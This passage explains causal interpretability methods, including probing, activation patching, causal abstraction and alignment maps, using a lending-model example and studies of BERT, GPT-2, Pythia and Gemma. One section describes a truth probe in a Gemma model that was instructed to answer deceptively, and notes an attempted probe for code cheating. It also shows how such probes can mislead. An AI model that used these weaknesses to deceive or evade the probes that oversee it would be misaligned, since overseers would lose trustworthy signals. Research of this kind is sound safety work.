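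This makes the sensitivity results hard to interpret. In the job data, changing gender shifts the true label probabilities by 0.37 in total. The shift was 0.36 for a small Qwen model trained on the data and 0.21 for GPT-4o, which was not. Toker and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details. But part of the 0.21 may come from education and experience, so we can't tell from it how much GPT-4o uses gender itself. In the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race, at 0.72 compared with a true effect of 0.48, so it isn't insensitive to demographic details in general.

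LIBERTy also reverses an earlier result from CEBaB, where editing reviews with a language model had predicted effects better than matching, which uses a similar real review instead. Toker and colleagues measured how often each method correctly ordered the effects of two changes; guessing would score roughly 0.5. Language-model edits scored 0.49, even when the prompt distinguished the concepts to hold fixed from those that should change. The best matching method scored 0.74. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human editors who made CEBaB, which doesn't help when the correct answer comes from a causal graph.

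The same kind of test can check a model's written explanations of its own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept affects a language model's answer with how often the model's explanation mentions that concept. If a loan model's explanations often cited the applicant's postcode but changing it never affected the decision, they would credit a correlated but causally idle feature, as numerical attributions can.

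### What a probe finds

Editing text can't show where a model stores information about a concept or which of its internal calculations use it. To investigate this, researchers often start with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read a property from the model's activations. For example, a probe might predict from a word's activations whether the word is a noun. Even if the probe is accurate, the model may not use this information.

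A probe can mislead in two ways in the lending model. Suppose the network stores both postcode and income but calculates its score from income alone. A probe for postcode will be perfectly accurate even though postcode is idle. Now suppose the network stores only income. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of northerners and 20 per cent of southerners earn 80. A probe that predicts "north" for everyone who earns 80 and "south" for everyone else is right 80 per cent of the time, although the network has no separate record of postcode.

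Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe may identify the word and infer the category from it. They instead use word identity, grammar and other features together to reconstruct the activations, then leave one feature out and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. If leaving out grammar makes no difference, word identity may explain the probe's success. In their experiments, grammar and word identity each contributed something that the other did not. But they note that their method only observes the network, so it cannot show which features the network uses.

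Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied the first problem, stored but unnecessary information, in an early experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on about 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the answers. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes then recovered tense from both kinds of network with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

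Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, and was again about the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

The researchers also added a random property that was irrelevant to the task. The networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and half of the strings had a c inserted at a random position after the first letter. A probe could still detect the c much more often than chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it, perhaps because they had less capacity for unnecessary information.

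These experiments show that a probe can find information that a network doesn't need, but not that the information is causally idle. The network might still change its output slightly when a c appears, just as classifiers that had never seen a watermark still responded to one. To find out, we have to change the information and check whether the output changes.

### Removing what the probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT's ability to predict words and removed one grammatical property at a time from its final activations:

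1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses, so that the activations no longer vary along them.
3. Train another probe on what is left, and repeat until the probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

The remaining activations then go to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent, because the input in this test included the word it had to predict.

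| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
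| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT clearly uses part of speech, because removing that information from its activations does far more damage than removing random directions. The evidence that it uses grammatical role is much weaker, because removing that information means removing 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 dimensions destroys nearly everything.

Phrase boundaries seem to be a correlated but causally idle feature. Probes detect them with an accuracy of 83 to 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer, yet word prediction improves very slightly when information about them is removed. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not show how important a property is to the model.

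This result may depend on the layer and on whether the word to be predicted is hidden. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, in which case they would be idle only in the final one. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7 to between 56 and 57 per cent, while random removal lowered it by less than half a percentage point. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word from its context.

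Removal can also make an idle property look important. In the network that stores only income, the only way to stop a probe from predicting the postcode is to remove income. That would change the score, so the postcode would seem to matter. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the model the correct labels for the removed property and retraining its last step. If performance recovers, losing the property itself probably caused the drop. Knowing the postcode would not fully restore the lending scores, so the check would reveal the mistake. In BERT, performance recovered almost completely for every property except grammatical role, where accuracy reached only 74 per cent.

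Removing information is also different from changing it. The clerk changes the postcode from north to south rather than erasing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) makes this distinction and notes that earlier work either only removed information or changed it by methods that were harder to control.

### A truth probe and the features behind it

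In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one of Google's open language models. They instructed the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". The probe could use the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into a sum of features, each with its own direction and level of activity. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a tiny change in the feature's activity.

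The rankings had little in common. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both, although chance alone would give fewer than one. The researchers then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped. With 16 features in each group, the averages over five runs were:

| Features removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
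| Chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Largest response to a tiny change | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing a larger group of 54 shared features flipped 27 per cent of answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" in all these tests, so the flips were not due to incoherent output.

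The features most aligned with the probe therefore affect the probe's reading more than the shared features do but affect the model's answers less, which makes them weak causes rather than idle ones. The gap narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, with shared features flipping 12.2 per cent of answers and probe-only features 8.5 per cent. Random features are a weak baseline because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing.

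The first row of the table also shows that the probe was of some use as a guide. Those features came from the probe too, but their selection took into account how active each one was. A feature can point in exactly the probe's direction and contribute nothing because it is never active. Similarly, a feature's contribution in a linear model is its coefficient times its value, not the coefficient alone.

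The shared features do not control honesty either. Removing them simply made the model more likely to answer "False". In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

The study covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one main task. An attempt to repeat the analysis in a different model, with a probe for cheating in computer code, failed early. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the signal that the probe used, so removing the autoencoder's features had almost no effect on the original probe. A researcher who had not checked how much of the signal was preserved could have mistaken this result for evidence that the features were idle.

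The features may also be mislabeled. Tiwari and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues (2026), who found that features selected as "reasoning" features often track particular words instead. A feature that responds to "therefore" would be more active in text that contains reasoning, even if the model doesn't use it to reason.

### Readable from the beginning of training

Information may become readable long before a model uses it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) follows six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, through training. It uses eight of the developers' released training checkpoints for each size, the earliest from step 1,000 of 143,000, and four types of task.

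Probes could read the relevant property almost perfectly in every model at step 1,000. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. In the largest model, the AUROC for the answers rose from 0.52, near chance, to 0.91 during training.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations, a technique called *steering*, to test whether it affected the answers, and compared the result with adding random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In four of the other five, the effect was the opposite of the one expected, and all four were within the first 2,000 training steps. It would not be surprising for chance alone to produce one or two such results each way.

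These results support the claim that readable directions may be poor ways to control a model. They don't support the suggestion in the paper's subtitle that these directions become causal later, because no steering effect was statistically clear after step 8,000. The measurements were too imprecise to rule out small effects in large models. Typical random variation in the two largest models was about 0.03, while the largest effect in the study was 0.016. Xun repeated the study on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, and found a similar but weaker pattern.

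By contrast, completely removing Gemma's truth direction flipped 18 per cent of answers. The two studies used different models and tasks, and removing a direction is not the same as adding more of it. Together they suggest that a probe's direction can be nearly idle or quite important, and that we can't tell which from the probe's accuracy.

### When an idle direction looks active

Interventions on activations can also give the wrong answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a common one, *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on one text, store some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another text, such as "The Colosseum is in". If the model then names the city from the first text, the inserted activations probably carry information about location. Researchers can also patch just one direction and leave the rest of the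 activations unchanged. Tests of causal abstraction, which compare a network with a simpler causal model, rely on similar swaps.

Patching one direction can make a feature look active when the network ignores it. Suppose a lending network stores three numbers:

- a is 1 for north and 0 for south, and nothing later in the network reads it
- b is 0 for every applicant
- c is income divided by 100

The output is c + 0.8b. Since b is always 0, every applicant's score depends only on income, and postcode is idle.

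A southerner who earns 40 has the activations (0, 0, 0.4) and a score of 0.40. A northerner who earns 80 has (1, 0, 0.8) and a score of 0.80. Now suppose that a researcher looks for a direction that controls the score and finds the one that combines a and b equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching the northerner's value along v into the southerner's activations gives

$$(0, 0, 0.4) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,v = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4),$$

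and the output becomes 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80. The southerner now has exactly the northerner's score. Since v separates northerners from southerners perfectly, it would be easy to conclude that the network uses postcode.

Patching a alone has no effect, and neither does patching b alone, because b is 0 for both applicants. Patching along the chosen direction works because a differs between the two applicants, and the direction turns half of that difference into a change in b. The network responds to b, but b never changes in normal use, so setting it to 0.5 gives later parts of the network an off-distribution input, much like the impossible applications that marginal Shapley values can require.

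*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion and reports that it also occurs in a real language task and with more than one direction. In a reply the following year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers explanations that most people would find natural. They attributed the practical examples to how the researchers had trained and tested their directions.

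The toy network still shows that a successful patch has more than one explanation. The patch proves that setting a direction to a certain value can control the output, but the network may not normally control its output that way. Patching a and b separately would expose the problem in the toy network, but in a real network nobody knows in advance how to divide a direction into such parts.

### When an active part looks idle

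The opposite error occurs when one part of a network compensates for the loss of another. Suppose that one part writes income divided by 100 into the activations, and a later part checks whether this number is there and supplies it if it is missing. The score is the sum of what the two parts write. For an applicant who earns 80:

| Intervention | First part writes | Later part writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
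| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Remove the first part | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Remove the later part | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first part and hold the later one at its original value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either part alone does not change the score, so both look idle, although normally only the first part contributes to it. Removing the first part does change the score if the later part is held at its original value. In Woodward's terms, the first part is a direct cause of the score but not a total cause. This differs from the case of the applicant with both a job and a guarantor, where both conditions are present from the start, because the later part is a backup that has no effect until the first part fails.

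Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found components that copy the right name into the answer. When they disabled those components, others that normally contributed little did some of the copying instead.

Freezing the rest of the network prevents compensation, but it may push the network into an unnatural state. In the toy network, for example, an income of 80 never naturally occurs with two parts that both write 0. Without freezing, compensation can hide a part's effect. Running both tests is more informative than running either alone, because a part that matters only when everything else is frozen probably has a backup.

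Effects can also cancel within a group of features. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more of the shared features from Gemma, the proportion of flipped answers rose to 31 per cent at 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent at 126. Removing the last 30 undid about two-thirds of the effect, which a test of the full group alone would have missed.

Counting flipped answers can also hide effects. An answer flips only if the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes sign, so a feature could considerably weaken a strong preference without flipping the answer. In two of the twelve categories of statement, removing 16 shared features flipped no answers. Tiwari and colleagues think the model's preferences in those categories may have been too strong for such a small change to reverse. Checking whether the features were idle there would require measuring the change in preference itself.

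## Why a network's causal structure is hard to identify

The toy networks in the previous section came with labels, so we knew that one number stored the postcode and another the income. A trained network has no such labels, but anyone with a copy can read every weight, change any number during a calculation and rerun the network as often as they like. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this to having unlimited power to record and alter the activity of a brain. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that even with that power, researchers would be far from understanding thought.

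We know exactly how each number in a network affects the others, but not how concepts such as negation or income affect the output, because a concept may not correspond to any single number. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, part of a network checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is 1 if they differ. A 0 in the first neuron could mean that the inputs are equal or that x₂ is larger, so only the two neurons together represent equality.

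### One layer, two descriptions

Suppose a lending network has a layer with two units. h₁ stores income divided by 100, and h₂ is 1 for a northern postcode and 0 for a southern one. The rest of the network returns h₁ as the score. If we change h₂ and hold h₁ fixed, the score stays the same, so postcode is causally idle.

But we could also describe the layer with these two variables:

$$p = h_2, \qquad r = h_1 - (0.48 + 0.24\,h_2)$$

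The average score is 0.72 in the north and 0.48 in the south, so r measures how far an applicant is above or below the average for her area. This description contains the same information, because we can recover h₁ from p and r. In the new variables, the score is

$$0.48 + 0.24\,p + r.$$

The northern applicant who earns 80 has p = 1 and r = 0.08. The table shows what happens under each description if we change her postcode to south.

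| Description of the layer | What we hold fixed | New values of h₁ and h₂ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode | Her income of 80 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.80 |
| Income relative to the area, and postcode | Her position 0.08 above the local average | 0.56 and 0 | 0.56 |

Postcode is idle in the first row and active in the second, although the network is the same and p equals h₂. The rows differ only in what "holding everything else fixed" means. This is why Woodward defines a direct cause relative to a chosen set of variables.

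Geiger and colleagues describe a similar case with logic gates. A circuit has four inputs. B₁ records whether the first two match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. We can replace B₂ with a variable D that records whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. The output is then a copy of D, and B₁ is idle. No information is lost, because B₁ and D together determine B₂.

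An application form has separate boxes for income and postcode, so we can treat each box as a variable. A network's neurons are not obviously the right variables, because researchers have found that many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and that a concept can be spread over many neurons.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A common approach is to propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network implements it. *Causal abstraction* is a relation in which interventions on a simple high-level model match interventions on a network's internal states. Formally, we need a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω that translates interventions. For every intervention i that we consider,

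$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i).$$

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same outcome as when we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm.

An *alignment map* specifies where to find the algorithm's variables in the network. It is a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, as p and r did above, and some of these coordinates are then assigned to each variable. To test the map, researchers use *interchange interventions*, which apply activation patching to these coordinates:

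1. Copy the coordinates assigned to a variable from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base.
2. Convert the coordinates back into activations and let the network finish.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the outputs match. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, starts with a proposed algorithm and trains the alignment map to maximize this accuracy.

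Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the method to GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. The network always gave the right answer, but it could have computed the sum in several ways, such as adding X and Y first, or Y and Z. Each possibility corresponds to an algorithm with one intermediate variable, P.

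For example, let the base be 1 + 2 + 3 and the source be 5 + 8 + 4. If P is X + Y, the source gives P = 13. Putting this into the base calculation gives 13 + 3 = 16. Other algorithms predict different outputs for the same pair:

| What P stores | Value of P in the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| Z | 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |
| X + Y | 13 | 13 + 3 = 16 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
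| X + Y + Z | 17 | 17 |

Pîslar and colleagues could find separate coordinates for X, Y and Z in the first four of the network's twelve layers. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, X + Y predicted more of the swaps correctly than the other two partial sums did, but still only some of them.

The total scored perfectly in every layer, even early ones where the network apparently had not added anything yet. This is possible because swapping coordinates that carry all three numbers has the same effect on the answer as swapping a finished total. So a perfect score does not prove that the network has already calculated the variable.

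A partial score is also hard to interpret. If 70 per cent of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be roughly right or a misleading description of a different process. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a network may use different algorithms for different inputs. They therefore combine algorithms by assigning each input to the one that fits it best, and assign the rest to the trivial algorithm, which specifies no intermediate steps.

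They also tested this on a network trained to evaluate short logical expressions. In one comparison, where they required every swap to succeed, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination covered 75 per cent. Some of this gain comes from the method, since they chose the groups of inputs by which swaps succeeded. But if a network does use different algorithms for different inputs, a variable such as X + Y could be active for some sums and idle for others, and it would be wrong to call it active or idle for the whole network.

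### Many explanations for one small network

Even perfect scores don't necessarily identify one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

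One of the two methods for finding explanations was to find *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that matched it under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Both matched perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways.

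Explanations that fit the same network can disagree about which concepts it uses. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. "Both inputs are 1" is an intermediate variable in only the first algorithm, so there may be no single answer to whether the network uses this concept.

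When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one explanation under the algorithm method, and none did under the circuit method. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one candidate.

XOR has only four possible inputs, however, so an explanation can be tested on only a few cases. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, although the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so a more complicated task does not remove the problem by itself.

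Some of the ambiguity may come from using too few interventions. If either of two pathways is sufficient for the output, a circuit containing only one of them will pass the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that also intervening on single components resolves this case. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models, reports that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low but less common when it was high.

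### Matching algorithms to random networks

The alignment map itself is a further source of ambiguity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The number of possible inputs is finite or countably infinite, as it is for written text.
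- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable. For example, they show that a transformer, the usual type of language model, almost certainly satisfies the second before training if we ignore rounding.

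Roughly, the theorem holds because a swap combines coordinates from two inputs, and the result need not match the activations for any real input. An unrestricted map can therefore assign each combination to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts, treating every pair of inputs separately, as a lookup table would.

Two different algorithms can compute the lending score. One divides income by 100. The other uses the postcode to look up the local average, then adds the applicant's difference from it. If a lending network meets the five conditions, both algorithms are causal abstractions of it, so an unrestricted search could lead to the conclusion that the network uses postcode or that it doesn't.

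Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used the task from the previous section in which a model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

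With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent even for models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to complete the sentences correctly only around training step 3,000. A flexible enough map nevertheless gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage of training, so the map itself was evidently supplying much of the algorithm.

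### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations of the activations, which cannot treat each pair of inputs separately. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose with the model's own performance. We would expect this if the maps captured something the model had learned.

Sutter and colleagues say this result makes linear maps intuitively attractive, but they cannot formally justify preferring them. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have supplied part of the solution.

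Restricting the search can also hide a concept that the network uses. Suppose a network records "yes" by giving two units the same sign and "no" by giving them opposite signs. If all four combinations are equally common, no single direction separates yes from no, so a search along single directions would miss the concept. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on a simpler task, certain variables seemed hard to find in a network's third layer when the search used linear maps, but with non-linear maps they were as easy to find there as in earlier layers.

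Linear maps don't always prevent false positives either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connection to anything later in the model, so the model behaves exactly as before. Swapping activations along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb lets a difference in gender push the verb towards singular or plural. The model therefore appears to use gender to choose the verb.

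This resembles the misleading patch in the previous section, except that the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the researchers found such features using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

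### Testing the map on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. In one test in the Pythia experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the names used to evaluate the map differed from those used to train it. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so holding back some of the data was not a strict enough test.

This test is useful because it doesn't require us to decide in advance how complicated a map may be. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that it is best to study which maps to allow together with generalisation and prediction. In the lending network, a researcher could train a map on applicants from some towns and test it on applicants from others.

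Passing the test would not fully identify the network's causal structure. The descriptions (h₁, h₂) and (p, r) are both simple, linear and correct for every possible applicant, so we could not distinguish them by testing new applicants. They also predict the same result when we set both units to particular values. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions does not necessarily tell us where the network represents each high-level variable.

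### Settling for less than one explanation

Perhaps we don't need a unique explanation of a network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which involve different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might be equally satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

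In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask only whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that seem not to matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably share an explanation.

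The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs that combined a sorting network with a counting network.

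On the task with Mary and John, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This result agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. It is not entirely independent of those studies, though, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits they had found to decide which parts could safely be changed.

The method doesn't show whether either network uses a particular concept. But if two networks share an explanation, researchers could study the smaller one and apply what they learn to the larger one.

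### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend stating exactly what a claim is about before testing it. They sort claims and evidence into Pearl's three levels, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. The table applies these levels to a language model that reads loan applicants' letters.

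| Level | Question | What a negative result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the model's scores differ between northern and southern letters? | The scores don't vary with postcode in these letters. Postcode could still be active if another influence cancels it. |
| Intervention | If we change the postcode in many letters, does the average score change? | These edits have no average effect. Some scores could still rise while others fall. |
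| Counterfactual | Would this applicant's score have been different with another postcode? | Postcode made no difference to her score, given what we held fixed. |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims the hardest to verify. We can run a network on the same letter twice and change a few activations the second time, but it is hard to decide which activations count as "the postcode" and which to hold fixed. In the two-unit layer, the applicant's counterfactual score was either 0.80 or 0.56 depending on that decision.

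One study examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This does not mean that half of the findings were wrong, because the claims were classified partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls for researchers to state their assumptions, such as that patching activations does not switch on a normally dormant pathway.

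Joshi and colleagues also point out that some tasks tolerate more ambiguity than others. A linear classifier can separate refusals from other answers equally well using the original coordinates or a linear mixture of them. To steer a model, we may need to know which group of coordinates represents a concept. Editing one piece of knowledge is the most demanding case, because we need the individual coordinates. Calling a particular sparse autoencoder feature idle seems to require the same precision. But a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee a unique set of features, because different sets can reconstruct the activations almost equally well.

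### Which verdicts survive a change of description?

"This concept is idle" is therefore incomplete. We need to specify three things:

- **The variables**, including those we hold fixed
- **The interventions**, meaning which values we try and how we set them
- **The inputs** for which the claim is supposed to hold

A concept is idle relative to these choices if, with the other variables held fixed, no allowed intervention on it changes the output for any of the inputs.

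One change in the output is enough to establish that something is active, so testing more inputs or interventions with the same variables never reverses that conclusion. More tests can reverse a conclusion that something is idle, because the next input could be an exception. Changing the variables can reverse either conclusion.

Statements about specific changes to the activations depend less on how the network is described. In the lending network, changing (h₁, h₂) from (0.80, 1) to (0.80, 0) leaves the score at 0.80 under any description. In terms of p and r, it lowers p by 1 and raises r by 0.24, and the two effects cancel. So people can agree that this change doesn't affect the score, even if they disagree about whether to call it "changing the postcode".

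Some verdicts about groups of coordinates are also fairly robust. If changing any coordinates in a group has no effect while the coordinates outside it stay fixed, the group remains idle however we remix the coordinates within it. It also remains idle if we remix the outside coordinates among themselves, but it may not if we mix some of the group into them. This kind of mixing made p active, since r is a mixture of h₁ and h₂.

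The case for calling the postcode causally idle is strongest when a layer discards it altogether. If changing "north" to "south" in a letter leaves every activation in the layer unchanged, and all later calculations depend only on that layer, then the edit cannot affect the output, however we describe the layer. Such layers may be rare in language models, since different texts usually produce at least slightly different activations.

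Claims about which boxes on the application form are causally idle are easier to defend, because the lender has already chosen the variables. The form has separate boxes for income and postcode, and editing the postcode box never changes the score, however one describes the network's internal layers. But the lender could replace the income box with one for income relative to the local average and adjust the formula so that every applicant gets the same score as before. Editing the postcode box would then change the score.
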